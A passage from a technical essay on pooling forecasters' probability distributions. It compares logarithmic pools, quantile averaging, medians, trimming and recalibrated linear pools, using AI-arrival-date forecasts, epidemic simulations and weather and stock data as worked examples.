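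Other sources give different conditions for using the logarithmic pool. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) prefers it when an analyst can be certain that some experts' data sets are distinct. But in that case, a pool with weights that sum to 1 understates the evidence. *Joining and splitting models with Markov melding* (2016) states that external Bayesianity does not apply when the sources being combined have distinct data.

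For yes-or-no questions, *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* interprets logarithmic pooling as averaging the experts' Bayesian evidence, since each independent piece of evidence adds a fixed amount to an expert's log odds. Averaging is right if everyone has the same evidence, but separate evidence should be summed. Averaging log odds therefore gives the wrong answer for Mennen's two experts with independent evidence, as does averaging their probabilities. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives conditions under which a weighted sum of log odds, with weights that need not sum to 1, is the optimal combination for experts who start from 50%.

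When forecasters have separate evidence, both logarithmic rules also produce distributions that are too wide, though less so than the linear pool. In the earlier example of the two deviations, the central 80% interval contains the outcome 93% of the time for the logarithmic pool, 91% for the log-odds average and 96% for the linear pool. A general result by Gneiting and Ranjan implies that a log-odds average with positive weights summing to at most 1 cannot be the fully correct combination of distinct ideal forecasts that have continuous, strictly increasing CDFs.

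Averaging log odds can still do better than averaging probabilities when some forecasters have more recent information. A commenter on *Average probabilities, not log odds* simulated an event whose probability drifts over time until it resolves. Each expert reports the probability at a random moment, without knowing how late that moment is. The experts are calibrated, and the best forecast is the latest one. Later reports tend to be closer to 0 or 1, so it helps to give extreme answers more influence, as averaging log odds does. Averaging log odds beat averaging probabilities across a wide range of settings, and by more when the probability was more volatile. The commenter considered such toy models weak evidence about which rule to use in practice.

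### Properties that conflict

The logarithmic pool has a guarantee for the logarithmic score like the one the linear pool has for the CRPS. Its penalty equals the weighted average of the forecasters' penalties minus a constant that does not depend on the outcome, which is 1.3 for A and B. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes the underlying result, that the logarithmic pool maximizes the smallest improvement in the score across all possible outcomes. But the pool can still score much worse than the better forecaster. If the capability arrives at the start of 2045, the logarithmic pool's penalty is 3.1 higher than B's, whereas the linear pool's penalty can never be more than 0.69 higher than B's.

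Carvalho and colleagues mention another property, relative propensity consistency. It implies that the pooled ratio of two outcomes' probabilities depends only on the forecasters' ratios for those outcomes, and rises if all of those ratios rise. The logarithmic pool is the only rule with this property when there are at least three outcomes and some mild conditions hold. *LLM-Prior* (2025) chooses the logarithmic pool over the linear one for external Bayesianity and log-concavity, which are both good reasons if one needs those properties.

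The only rules that satisfy marginalization, zero preservation and external Bayesianity copy one forecaster and ignore the rest. Marginalization and zero preservation leave only linear pools, and a linear pool that gives weight to more than one forecaster is not externally Bayesian, as the example of 2032 shows. Genest found the same outcome in another paper, where two intuitively appealing axioms together lead to a consensus that ignores all but one opinion. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that Dennis Lindley, and Genest and Zidek in *Combining Probability Distributions* (1986), object to imposing such requirements because a pooled distribution is not any individual's belief and so need not behave as an individual's belief should.

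### Zeros and extreme tails

If one forecaster's density is zero on some date, the logarithmic pool's density is zero there too, however much weight the others have. Carvalho and colleagues note that a single expert can thus rule out large parts of the range. If no date has positive density from every forecaster, there is nothing to rescale and the pool does not exist. The theorem in *Characterization of externally Bayesian pooling operators* (1986) avoids this problem by assuming densities that are positive almost everywhere.

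Averaging the log odds of CDFs gives each forecaster a similar veto. If one forecaster gives a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for arrival by some date, the pooled probability takes that same value. If one gives 0% and another gives 100%, the average is undefined.

Answers close to zero have nearly the same effect. If B's chance of arrival by 2032 were 1 in a million instead of about 1 in 200, the log-odds average would fall from 6.4% to 0.1%, while the linear pool would stay at about 25%. This sensitivity is useful if B has good grounds for the smaller number. But forecasters rarely state such small probabilities, and analysts usually get them from the curve they fitted. For example, A's chance of arrival after the start of 2045 is about 7 in a million only because A's curve is normal. A logistic curve with the same 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles gives about 6 in 10,000, which raises the log-odds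 average for that period from 0.3% to 2.4%.

Mennen's essay adds that a more extreme probability does not always reflect stronger evidence. Suppose two experts predict 20 coin flips. One gives every sequence the same probability, about 1 in a million, and the other gives a particular sequence 10%. Only the second expert claims to know something special about the coin. A tiny probability for one exact month of arrival may likewise reflect only the large number of possible months.

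These problems arose in practice with the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, in which AI researchers estimated when machines would reach various milestones. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, considered combining the answers by averaging their log odds. For nearly every year, many of the respondents' fitted CDFs were indistinguishable from 0 or 1, which drove the average to 0 or 1. Part of the problem was numerical, because a computer can store a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ but rounds 1 − 10⁻¹⁸ to 1, which gives very high probabilities undue influence on the average. Better number formats might fix that, but many respondents had actually answered 0% or 100%. The median answer for full automation of labor within ten years was 0%, and more than a quarter of those asked about automating retail sales by 2073 answered 100%.

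The usual fix is winsorizing, which replaces every probability more extreme than a chosen cut-off with the cut-off. Adamczewski tried cut-offs of about 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and found that the choice greatly affected the results. A and B illustrate how large the effect can be.

| Smallest and largest probabilities allowed | Log-odds average's chance of arrival after the start of 2045 |
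|---|---|
| No limit | 0.3% |
| 0.1% and 99.9% | 3.1% |
| 1% and 99% | 9.1% |
| 10% and 90% | 25% |

The strictest cut-off gives the same answer for this date as the linear pool. In the survey data, too, Adamczewski found that averaging probabilities roughly matched averaging log odds with a cut-off of 1 in 10. He considered that cut-off quite extreme, partly because the survey had asked some respondents for their 10% and 90% dates, and it would be odd to then treat those probabilities as too extreme to trust. A cut-off of 1 in 10 also leaves the pooled curve without a 5% or 95% quantile, since the pooled probability can't fall below 10% or rise above 90%. Adamczewski used the winsorized average only for exploration and judged it unsuitable for a headline result.

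## Averaging quantiles

The shape that an analyst gives to the extreme tails matters much less when the rule averages dates instead of probabilities. With weights, the formula for the quantile average is

F⁻¹(p) = w₁F₁⁻¹(p) + … + wₙFₙ⁻¹(p), for each probability p

For A and B with equal weights, this gives a normal distribution with a mean of 2038.5 and a standard deviation of 4 years.

| Equal weights | 10% quantile | Median | 90% quantile | Arrival before 2035 | Arrival after the start of 2045 |
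|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 2029.5 | 2036.9 | 2049.2 | 43% | 25% |
| Quantile average | 2033.4 | 2038.5 | 2043.6 | 19% | 5% |
| Logarithmic pool | 2030.8 | 2035.4 | 2040.1 | 45% | 0.4% |

If we replace A's normal curve with the logistic curve that has the same 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, the last figure for the quantile average rises only from 5.2% to about 5.5%. The same replacement multiplied the log-odds average's figure by eight.

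Averaging quantiles is also easy. Cooke (2022) points out in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* that if every expert has stated a 5%, a 50% and a 95% quantile, an analyst can average each one across experts without fitting a curve. He lists the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which combined pandemic projections, among the method's users. But averaging years gives a different answer from averaging their logarithms, and a single forecaster whose 90% quantile is "never" makes the pooled 90% quantile infinite.

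### Origin and premise

Quantile averaging comes from psychology, where it is often called "Vincentizing". The Psychonomic Society's *On being SMARTer than Vincent* traces the name to the biologist S. B. Vincent, who did something similar in 1912, and credits the cognitive scientist Roger Ratcliff with the formal description. Ratcliff's paper appeared in 1979, and Thomas and Ross published mathematical results on the method a year later. Sternberg (2023) notes in *Combining reaction-time distributions to conserve shape* that psychologists also use the name for a procedure of Ratcliff's that sorts each person's reaction times into equal-sized bins and works with the bin means.

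Psychologists averaged quantiles to get a group curve that looks like an individual's. Suppose one person's reaction times cluster around 400 milliseconds and another's around 600. Pooling the measurements gives two humps, a pattern neither person shows, while averaging the quantiles gives one hump around 500. Forecasting aims instead to predict a single arrival date, which may fall far from the typical forecaster's curve.

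When the curves are forecasts, the method therefore needs a further premise, which Howerton and colleagues state: each prediction is a noisy sample from a higher-order distribution. On this view, the forecasters are all trying to report the same distribution. They get its width about right, but random errors shift their curves earlier or later. Averaging should cancel those shifts, as it does sampling errors.

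Suppose the right distribution has a standard deviation of 4 years and each forecaster reports it shifted by a random amount with a standard deviation of 6 years. With many forecasters, the linear pool has a standard deviation of about √(16 + 36), or 7.2 years. The quantile average has a standard deviation of 4 years, and its centre gets closer to the centre of the right distribution as more forecasters join.

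### Mean, variance and shape

In *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013) compared the two averages mathematically and found that they have the same mean but the quantile average has the lower variance.

Both results follow from a way of drawing random dates. If a probability p is drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, A's date at that level is a random draw from A's distribution, so the mean of A's distribution is the average of its quantile function over all p. The pooled quantile function is a weighted average of the forecasters' quantile functions, so its mean is the weighted average of their means, which is also the mean of the linear pool.

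For the variance, consider the squared dates. At each p, the square of the average date is at most the average of the squared dates. Averaging over p shows that the quantile average's mean squared date is at most the linear pool's. Since the two means are equal, the variance can't be larger either. The exact difference is

Var(linear pool) − Var(quantile average) = ∫ Σ wᵢ(Fᵢ⁻¹(p) − F⁻¹(p))² dp

with p running from 0 to 1. For A and B this is 6.5² + 1² = 43.25. The first term comes from the distance between their means and the pooled mean, and the second from the difference between their standard deviations and the pooled one. The variance falls from 59.25 to 16. The same argument works for every even power of the date, which is how Fakoor, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Flexible Model Aggregation for Quantile Regression*, state the theorem. They add that lower variance is desirable only if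 it does not cost calibration, so the theorem alone is no argument for either rule.

The third property is that averaging the quantiles of distributions from the same location-scale family gives another member of that family. A location-scale family is a set of distributions that differ only by shifting and stretching, such as all normal curves or all logistic curves. Their quantile functions have the form θ + σL⁻¹(p), where L is the family's standard curve, θ sets the location and σ the scale. Averaging these functions averages the θs and the σs, while L stays the same. For normal forecasts, this means averaging the standard deviations, as *Risk Measures Estimation Under Wasserstein Barycenter* (2020) also derives. The average of A and B therefore has a standard deviation of (3 + 5)/2 = 4.

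Thomas and Ross showed that location-scale families are the only ones that quantile averaging preserves in this way. *Vincentization Revisited* (Genest, 1992) showed that quantile averaging is the only rule that preserves shape if the pooled date at each quantile level must be a function of the forecasters' dates at that level, with the same function used at every level.

Whether this is an advantage depends on how much one trusts the shape. Fakoor and colleagues observe that preserving normality is appropriate if the quantity is normally distributed, but a problem if each forecaster, or the analyst, chose a normal curve only for convenience. Thomas and Ross recommended plotting one distribution's quantiles against another's to check whether the points lie on a straight line. Sternberg had found no case in the psychological literature of anyone doing this before averaging quantiles. With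 three stated dates per forecaster, the check is weak, but it can reveal that one forecaster has a long late tail and another does not.

### Harmonic means and Wasserstein distance

There are two other ways to describe the quantile average, and each has figured in arguments about whether to use it. One involves densities. The slope of the quantile function is 1 divided by the density, so taking the slope of both sides of the pooling formula gives

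1/f(F⁻¹(p)) = w₁/f₁(F₁⁻¹(p)) + … + wₙ/fₙ(Fₙ⁻¹(p))

The pooled density at the pooled p quantile is thus the weighted harmonic mean of the forecasters' densities at their own p quantiles. At their medians, A's density is 13.3% per year and B's is 8.0%. The harmonic mean of these is 10.0%, which is the pooled density at 2038.5.

The harmonic mean is pulled strongly towards the smallest number. Cooke gives the example of 0.01 and 0.99, which have an arithmetic mean of 0.5, a geometric mean of 0.099 and a harmonic mean of 0.0198. In *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments…”*, Bamber, Aspinall and Cooke (2016) conclude that wherever one expert gives a low density, the pooled density tends to be low regardless of the other experts. This is true of densities at matching quantiles, but it can be false of densities at the same date. At 2038.5, for example, A's density is 1.3%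 per year and B's is 3.4%, but the pooled density is 10.0%.

The formula is a better guide to the tails. Fakoor and colleagues prove that if the heavier-tailed of two forecasts is log-concave, their quantile average has a thinner far tail than that forecast. The linear pool's far tail stays proportional to that forecast's. B gives a 2.3% chance of arrival after the start of 2055, the linear pool 1.1%, and the quantile average about 0.002%.

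As one remedy, Fakoor and colleagues consider letting the weights vary with the probability level. Relying entirely on A for the 10% quantile and on B for the 90% quantile would give a range of 2028.2 to 2051.4. But the opposite choice would put the 10% quantile at 2038.6 and the 90% quantile at 2035.8, which is impossible. Sorting the dates fixes this, and Fakoor and colleagues prove that sorting never worsens the quantile version of the CRPS. Choosing good weights for each level takes many past outcomes.

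The other description uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along the time axis to turn one distribution into another. *Distributional synthetic controls* (2020) gives the version relevant here, the 2-Wasserstein distance:

W₂(F, G) = √( ∫ (F⁻¹(p) − G⁻¹(p))² dp )

The distance between A and B is √(13² + 2²), or 13.2 years. The barycenter of several distributions is the one with the smallest weighted sum of squared distances to all of them. For distributions over a single quantity, it is unique and equal to the quantile average, because the date with the smallest sum of squared gaps to several dates is their average, and this is true at each probability level separately. *Estimating the Wasserstein barycenter of one-dimensional distributions under sparse sampling* (2026) uses this result to estimate the barycenter.

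*Barycentric model aggregation in the Wasserstein space of distributions* (2025) presents the barycenter as the aggregate with the least discrepancy from all the models. The linear pool has the same kind of advantage under a different measure of distance, since it minimizes the sum of the squared vertical gaps between its CDF and the models' CDFs.

Changing the exponent in the Wasserstein distance also changes the combined distribution, or barycenter. *p-Wasserstein barycenters* (2024) gives an example with five normal curves, four of them similar and one very different. With an exponent near 1, the outlier has almost no effect on the barycenter. With an exponent of 2, the barycenter is the quantile average, in which the outlier has a weight of one fifth. With very large exponents, the barycenter approaches the midpoint between the earliest and latest dates at each quantile level, as if the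 four similar curves were one.

### Disagreement and the pooled width

Cooke's objection is that the quantile average's width takes no account of how far apart the forecasters are. Let X₁ to Xₙ be the forecasters' dates at one randomly chosen probability level. The quantile average is the distribution of their weighted average, so its variance is

Var(quantile average) = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼ cov(Xᵢ, Xⱼ)

Adding ten years to every date in one forecast does not change any covariance, so the means have no effect on the pooled variance. Furthermore, no covariance can exceed the product of the two standard deviations, which leads to a chain of inequalities:

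Var(quantile average) ≤ (Σ wᵢσᵢ)² ≤ Σ wᵢσᵢ² ≤ Var(linear pool)

For A and B, the four numbers are 16, 16, 17 and 59.25. Cooke calls this variance shrinkage. Nearly all of the difference comes from the last step, from 17 to 59.25, where the linear pool adds the variance of the means.

If B's mean moves from 2045 to 2075, the linear pool's standard deviation rises from 7.7 to 21.9 years, while the quantile average's stays at 4. The quantile average then has a mean of 2053.5 and a 10–90% range of 2048.4 to 2058.6. A considers arrival after 2048.4 all but impossible, and B gives arrival before 2058.6 a chance of about 1 in 2,000. The quantile average therefore gives 80% to a period that both forecasters practically rule out. The logarithmic pool has the same defect. Even with B's mean at 2045, A gives only 32% and B only 38% to the quantile average's 10–90% range.

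An earlier version of this dispute concerned sea level. De Vries and van de Wal (2015), in *How to interpret expert judgment assessments of 21st century sea-level rise*, reanalysed a study in which experts had estimated how much melting ice sheets would contribute. They fitted a curve through the experts' quantiles and called the result a consensus distribution. Bamber and colleagues replied that if the fit minimized squared errors, it was just a roundabout way of averaging quantiles, which they described as a common mistake among students trying to average distributions. In their *Response to commentary by J. L. Bamber, W. P. Aspinall and R. M. Cooke* (2016), de Vries and van de Wal admitted that the name was perhaps inappropriate and said they had aimed to show how widely the experts differed. To see that, readers need the experts' individual answers alongside the pooled curve, because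 differences between the experts' central estimates don't affect the curve's width.

The objection has force even if one accepts the premise of random shifts, because the pooled centre is then an estimate from a sample of forecasters, and a sample of two gives a poor estimate. The usual formula gives the average of two readings 13 years apart a standard error of 6.5 years. Combining that with the standard deviation of 4 years gives √(6.5² + 4²), or 7.6 years, almost exactly the width of the linear pool. With a hundred forecasters split evenly between A's and B's dates, the same calculation gives 4.1 years, provided that their errors are independent. The premise therefore justifies the narrow curve for a large group of independent forecasters, but not for a pair.

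### The chance of arrival by a given year

The quantile average is immune to agenda manipulation for quantiles, as the linear pool is for probabilities. Its median depends only on the forecasters' medians, so survey organizers can't change it by also asking for 25% and 75% quantiles. But its probability of arrival by 2035 depends on more than the forecasters' probabilities of arrival by 2035.

The pooled probability of arrival by 2035 is 19% for A and B, because A reaches 19% at 2029.4, B reaches it at 2040.6, and the average of those dates is 2035. To find this, an analyst has to know both curves at dates well away from 2035. If B's forecast instead had a mean of 2055 and a standard deviation of 10 years, B's chance of arrival by 2035 would still be 2.3% and A's would still be 84%, but the pooled chance would fall from 19% to 9.5%. The linear pool would stay at 43%.

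The pooled chance can even move in the wrong direction. If A halves their standard deviation to 1.5 years, A's chance of arrival by 2035 rises from 84% to 98% and B's does not change, yet the pooled chance drops from 19% to 14%. This happens because narrowing A's curve makes A's early quantiles later, and the pooled chance at the start of 2035 still depends on those quantiles. This is a concern for anyone who wants a probability for a particular policy deadline.

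For normal curves, a simple formula shows where the influence lies. Measure how many standard deviations 2035 falls after each forecaster's mean, which is 1 for A and −2 for B, and average these numbers with weights proportional to the standard deviations:

(3 × 1 + 5 × (−2)) / (3 + 5) = −0.875

The wider forecast has more influence on this scale, the opposite of the logarithmic pool. But A can't pull the pooled mean closer to A's own mean by claiming to be more certain, which does work with the logarithmic pool.

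### The defenders' reply

Those who favour quantile averaging argue that the linear pool's extra width is often unwarranted, since a linear pool of calibrated forecasts is too wide. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) makes this argument precise for the CRPS. If outcomes were drawn from a forecast's distribution, its average CRPS would be ½E|X − X′|, half the expected distance between two independent draws. This implied score is 1.7 years for A and 2.8 years for B.

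Suppose that, over many questions, each forecaster's average actual score matches their implied score. The quantile average's implied score is the average of the forecasters' implied scores, which is 2.3 years for A and B. Its actual score is never worse than the average of their actual scores. Its actual score is therefore never worse than its implied score, so it isn't overconfident by this measure. The linear pool's implied score is worse than the forecasters' average implied score by the disagreement term from the earlier formula for its CRPS. Its actual score is better than their average actual score by the same amount, so it is underconfident by twice that term.

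This reply is sound for forecasters who are realistic on average, and it does not depend on the premise of random shifts. It does not help if the forecasters are overconfident, because the quantile average will then usually be too narrow as well. Quantile averaging also does not eliminate underconfidence. In the example of the two deviations, where each forecaster knows half of what determines the date, the quantile average's central 80% interval contains the outcome 93% of the time. The same is true of the logarithmic pool, because the two methods give the same result for normal distributions with equal standard deviations.

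Lichtendahl and colleagues also argue, as a second reply, that the quantile average can be the better forecast because of its shape, even when the linear pool is already overconfident and the quantile average is narrower still. A linear pool of A and B has a dip in the middle and spreads probability over both forecasters' outer tails. If the date is most likely to fall between the two forecasts, that shape is wrong regardless of the curve's width.

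| Arrival at the start of | Linear pool's CRPS (years) | Quantile average's CRPS (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 2032 | 3.3 | 4.4 |
| 2035 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 2040 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 2045 | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The quantile average does better than the linear pool if the capability arrives between the two medians, and worse if it arrives at either median. Cooke cites 49 expert studies in which quantile averaging was often overconfident, while Lichtendahl and colleagues cite economists' forecasts of growth and inflation in which it beat the linear pool.

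### Choosing by what the disagreement means

Taylor and Meng respond to the conflicting advice by treating the choice of method as an empirical question for each application. Answering it requires known outcomes, but when the forecast is of a single arrival date, the outcome is not known until it is too late to choose. For such cases, Howerton and colleagues propose using the linear pool if one believes the disagreement among the distributions reflects real uncertainty, and the quantile average if one believes it is only noise.

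They tested this advice on simulated epidemics in a population of 1,000. Four models assumed different average transmission rates, and two also assumed that immunity wanes. Waning greatly affected the total number of cases in a year. An epidemic either died out after one wave, with 500 to 1,000 cases, or became endemic, with 1,500 to 2,000. The quantile average had one of its peaks between 1,000 and 1,500, a range that had little probability in the models with or without waning. The linear pool had the better CRPS for 84% of the simulated outcomes.

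Waning hardly affected the peak number of weekly cases, so the models' forecasts of the peak differed mainly because their transmission rates differed. The quantile average scored better for 54% of outcomes, and for 71% when the true transmission rate was the average of the models' rates. These results support the criterion, but Howerton and colleagues built the simulated truths from the same kinds of model as the forecasts, so they didn't test cases where every model missed something important.

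Cooke accepts quantile averaging only for interpolation. Suppose experts have given distributions for how widely a pollutant spreads across the wind at 10 and at 20 kilometres from its source, and we need a distribution for 15. The two distributions are for different quantities, so the difference between them is not uncertainty about either. A linear pool could be wider than the distribution at 20 kilometres, which makes no sense if uncertainty grows with distance. Likewise, if A's curve were for an easier capability and B's for a harder one, the quantile average would be a reasonable guess for a capability halfway between them.

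When A and B forecast the same capability, the choice of rule depends on why their forecasts differ. If they use the same model and differ only because each estimated its inputs from a small sample, averaging their dates makes sense. If A thinks that existing methods will suffice and B thinks that a further discovery is necessary, the average, 2038.5, may be an unlikely date on either view. Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that forecasts often mix both kinds of disagreement and that the information needed to separate them may be unavailable. They suggest using one rule within groups of similar forecasts and another between groups, and checking whether the choice of rule changes the decision. Using the linear pool when the quantile average is appropriate exaggerates the chance of extreme outcomes and may prompt drastic action. The opposite mistake can leave decision makers unprepared for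 such outcomes.

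## Taking the median, trimming and recalibrating

The linear pool and the quantile average set the pooled distribution's width by formula, whether or not that width suits the outcomes. For A and B, the linear pool has a standard deviation of 7.7 years and the quantile average has one of 4 years, but the right value could be between these or outside them. Several other rules let an analyst adjust the width. Analysts can use the median and trimming without past outcomes, while the other rules have parameters that they fit to a track record.

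### The median

In *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (2013), Stephen Hora and three co-authors propose taking the median of the forecasters' cumulative probabilities at each date. They show that, under certain conditions, this vertical median gives the same curve as the horizontal one, which takes the median date at each probability. Vertical and horizontal averages, by contrast, can give very different curves.

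Counting forecasters shows why the median probabilities and the median dates give the same curve. Suppose an odd number of forecasters give continuous, strictly increasing CDFs, and the median probability at year x is p. Everyone with a higher probability at x reaches p before x, and everyone with a lower one reaches p after x. The two groups are the same size, so x is also the median date at probability p. Taylor and Meng proved that, with an odd number of forecasters, taking the median along a tilted line also gives this curve. Because the counting depends only on order, taking the median of the log odds instead of the probabilities makes no difference either.

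With an even number of forecasters, the median is the average of the two middle values, so the vertical and horizontal medians can differ. The theorem doesn't apply to A and B alone, because their vertical median is the linear pool and their horizontal median is the quantile average.

Suppose a third forecaster, C, gives a normal distribution with a mean of 2036 and a standard deviation of 10 years. The median curve follows A's curve until 2030.3, where it reaches 28%, then C's until 2054, where it reaches 96%, and then B's. Its 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles are 2028.2, 2036.0 and 2048.8. When the curve switches from A to C, its density drops abruptly from 11% to 3% per year, although no forecaster expects anything to change in 2030.

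If B's mean moved from 2045 to 2075, none of those three quantiles would change. This robustness helps when outlying forecasts are mistakes. Yu, Taylor and Meng, in *Quantile-adaptive probabilistic forecast combining*, show 26 forecasts of weekly US Covid deaths, one of which stretches far beyond the other 25. They suggest that such outliers could come from software errors, recording errors or wrong assumptions. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub began with the quantile average and used the median from July 2020 until November 2021. But the median also ignores an outlier who knows something the others don't, like the person in the earlier example who looked up the genetic sequence.

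The median only partly solves the linear pool's calibration problem. According to Taylor and Meng, Hora and his co-authors found that the median of calibrated forecasts is still overdispersed, though less miscalibrated than the linear pool. With both averages, the mean of the combined forecast equals the average of the forecasters' means, but with the median it need not. For A, B and C, the median curve's mean is 2037.2, while the average of their means is 2037.7.

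### Trimming

Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl proposed a compromise between the mean and the median in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem* (2014). In the version that Howerton and colleagues use, the analyst ranks the forecasters' probabilities at each date, discards some of them and averages the rest. Exterior trimming discards the highest and lowest probabilities, which narrows the pooled distribution. The median is the most extreme form of exterior trimming. Interior trimming discards the central probabilities, which widens the pooled distribution.

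Howerton and colleagues illustrate the method with five normally distributed forecasts of the number of infections. Four have standard deviations of 10 and means of 100, 110, 120 and 130. The fifth has a mean of 140 and a standard deviation of 30. The pooled tails are as follows.

| Rule | Below 100 | Above 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Interior trimming (middle value discarded) | 17.1% | 16.5% |
| Linear pool of all five | 15.5% | 13.7% |
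| Exterior trimming (highest and lowest discarded) | 9.1% | 6.1% |
| Median | 9.1% | 2.3% |

Exterior trimming can discard different forecasters at different points along the curve. At 100 infections it removes the first and fourth forecasts, and at 130 it removes the first and fifth. The result is still a valid CDF, because when several curves all rise, the value at each rank, such as the second-highest, also rises. One can instead discard the whole distributions with the lowest and highest means, but this usually leaves fewer forecasters with any influence.

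Exterior trimming suits forecasts whose centres are far apart, since their linear pool is likely to be too wide. Interior trimming suits overconfident forecasts with similar centres. Trimming can be calculated without past outcomes, but choosing between the two methods requires judging whether the pool is too wide or too narrow, which past outcomes would show. The amount of trimming also matters more in a small group. Discarding one of five values removes 20% of the information, compared with 2% for one of 50. The two forecasts A and B are too few to trim.

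In their simulated epidemics, Howerton and colleagues added a model that assumed a higher transmission rate than any of the other models or simulated truths. For the peak number of weekly cases, discarding the highest and lowest probabilities improved the linear pool's CRPS for 69% of simulated outcomes, but a quantile average, trimmed or untrimmed, still had the best score for 59%. For cumulative cases, a linear pool, trimmed or untrimmed, had the best score for 70%. Trimming helped, but the choice between averaging probabilities and averaging quantiles mattered more. The test favoured trimming because the added model was wrong by design.

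### Adjusting each forecaster's spread

Meteorologists noticed that linear pools of reasonably calibrated weather forecasts were too wide, and they responded by narrowing each forecast before pooling. Gneiting and Ranjan generalize this method as the spread-adjusted linear pool:

G(x) = Σ wᵢ Fᵢ(μᵢ + (x − μᵢ)/c)

Here μᵢ is forecaster i's median, and c is a positive number shared by all forecasters. The formula stretches or shrinks each curve around its own median and then averages the probabilities. For normal curves, it multiplies every standard deviation by c. Setting c to 1 gives the ordinary linear pool. Calibrated forecasts require c below 1, and underdispersed ones may require 1 or more. Estimates of c in one weather study ranged from 0.65 to 1.03.

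An analyst fits the rule to past forecasts and outcomes by choosing the weights and c that maximize the average logarithm of the pooled density at the observed outcomes. This is the same as minimizing the average logarithmic score. According to Gneiting and Ranjan, giving each forecaster a separate c tends not to help unless some forecasts are drastically more dispersed than others.

For normal forecasts, the pooled variance is

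σ² = c² Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²

The parameter c affects only the first part, the forecasters' own uncertainty, so it can narrow the pool only slightly when two forecasters differ mainly about the central date. For A and B, the variance is 17c² + 42.25. Setting c to 0.77 reduces the pool's standard deviation from 7.7 to 7.2 years. Even with c close to zero, the standard deviation is still 6.5 years, with half the probability concentrated near 2032 and half near 2045.

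### Passing the pool through a beta curve

The beta-transformed linear pool corrects the combined probabilities instead of the individual forecasts:

G(x) = B(Σ wᵢFᵢ(x))

B is the CDF of a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two positive parameters, α and β. It takes the linear pool's probability and returns a corrected one. When both parameters are 1, B changes nothing. When both equal 2, it has a simple formula:

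B(u) = 3u² − 2u³

The linear pool of A and B gives a 75% chance of arrival by the start of 2045. Putting 0.75 into the formula gives 1.6875 − 0.84375, or about 84%, so the chance of a later arrival falls from 25% to 16%. The chance of arrival by 2035 falls from 43% to 40%. A probability of 50% stays at 50%, so the median is still 2036.9. The density still has two peaks, but the lowest point between them rises from 2.3% to 3.5% per year.

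Setting α and β to the same value below 1 widens the distribution. Setting them to different values also shifts it, toward later dates if α is larger, so the method can correct a consistent bias as well as the wrong width. As with the linear pool, the combined chance of arrival by 2035 depends only on the forecasters' probabilities for 2035. With the spread-adjusted pool, it also depends on their medians.

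Gneiting and Ranjan fit the weights, α and β by maximizing the average log density at past outcomes. The pooled density is

g(x) = [Σ wᵢfᵢ(x)] · b(Σ wᵢFᵢ(x))

where b is the density of the beta distribution. At a past outcome, the sum inside b is the linear pool's PIT value. If the weights are fixed, choosing α and β therefore means fitting a beta distribution to the linear pool's past PIT values. A hump-shaped histogram of those values leads to parameters above 1, which narrow the pool.

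In the earlier example of two calibrated forecasters who each know one of two deviations, the equally weighted pool's PIT variance is 1/24. A beta distribution has this variance when α and β are both 2.5. Recalibrating the linear pool with those values makes it roughly calibrated, and its central 80% interval then contains the outcome 80% of the time, compared with 96% before. However, recalibration can't recover the information that the forecasters didn't share.

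### Which pools can always reach the right dispersion

Gneiting and Ranjan call a pooling method flexibly dispersive if, for any set of forecasts and any distribution of the outcome, some choice of its parameters gives a PIT variance of 1/12. The linear pool isn't flexibly dispersive, because no weights can correct forecasts that are all too wide.

The spread-adjusted pool fails too. Their proof uses forecasters whose medians are all well above almost every outcome. Nearly all the pool's PIT values are then below 0.5, whatever the value of c, and values confined to half the range can't have a variance above 1/16. The pool is also overdispersed for every c if every outcome falls between the medians of two equally weighted forecasters, because its PIT values then all lie between 0.25 and 0.75.

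The beta-transformed pool is flexibly dispersive for continuous CDFs that strictly increase over the same range of dates. Small, equal values of α and β push every PIT value towards 0.5 and the variance towards zero. Suitable large values push the PIT values towards 0 and 1 and the variance towards its maximum of 1/4. The variance changes continuously with the parameters, so some choice of α and β gives a variance of exactly 1/12, even if all forecasters have equal weight.

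Flexible dispersivity is a limited guarantee, though, because a PIT variance of 1/12 does not ensure a flat histogram. The theorem also establishes only that suitable parameters exist, and finding them requires observed outcomes.

### Temperatures and stock returns

Gneiting and Ranjan tested the methods on forecasts of the daily maximum temperature at Seattle-Tacoma Airport, two days ahead. They used eight runs of a regional weather model, each with data from a different source. Each run gave a single temperature, which they corrected for bias and turned into a normal distribution. They fitted the pools to 500 days and tested them on the next 559.

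Their other study used daily returns of the S&P 500 stock index from 1962 to 1995. One forecast came from a model in which volatility changes over time, and the other from a simpler model of the average return. They fitted the pools to 4,133 days and tested them on 4,298.

| Results on the test days | Linear pool | Spread-adjusted | Beta-transformed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature: PIT variance (ideal 0.083) | 0.057 | 0.070 | 0.072 |
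| Temperature: typical standard deviation (degrees) | 2.15 | 1.79 | 1.77 |
| Temperature: average log density (higher is better) | −2.010 | −1.961 | −1.960 |
| Stock returns: PIT variance (ideal 0.083) | 0.079 | 0.083 | 0.084 |
| Stock returns: average log density (higher is better) | 3.469 | 3.470 | 3.470 |

For temperature, the fitted c was 0.77, and α and β were both 1.47. Both adjusted pools were much narrower than the linear pool and gave the actual temperatures about 5% more density on average. They were still somewhat too wide on the test days. Even the linear pool beat the best single forecast, which had an average log density of −2.041.

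For stock returns, c was 0.94, α was 1.10 and β was 1.08. The linear pool was only slightly too wide, so correcting it improved the density by only about 0.1%. A single model that used both sources of information, changing volatility and a changing average return, scored 3.473, better than any of the pools.

### Averaging along a tilted line

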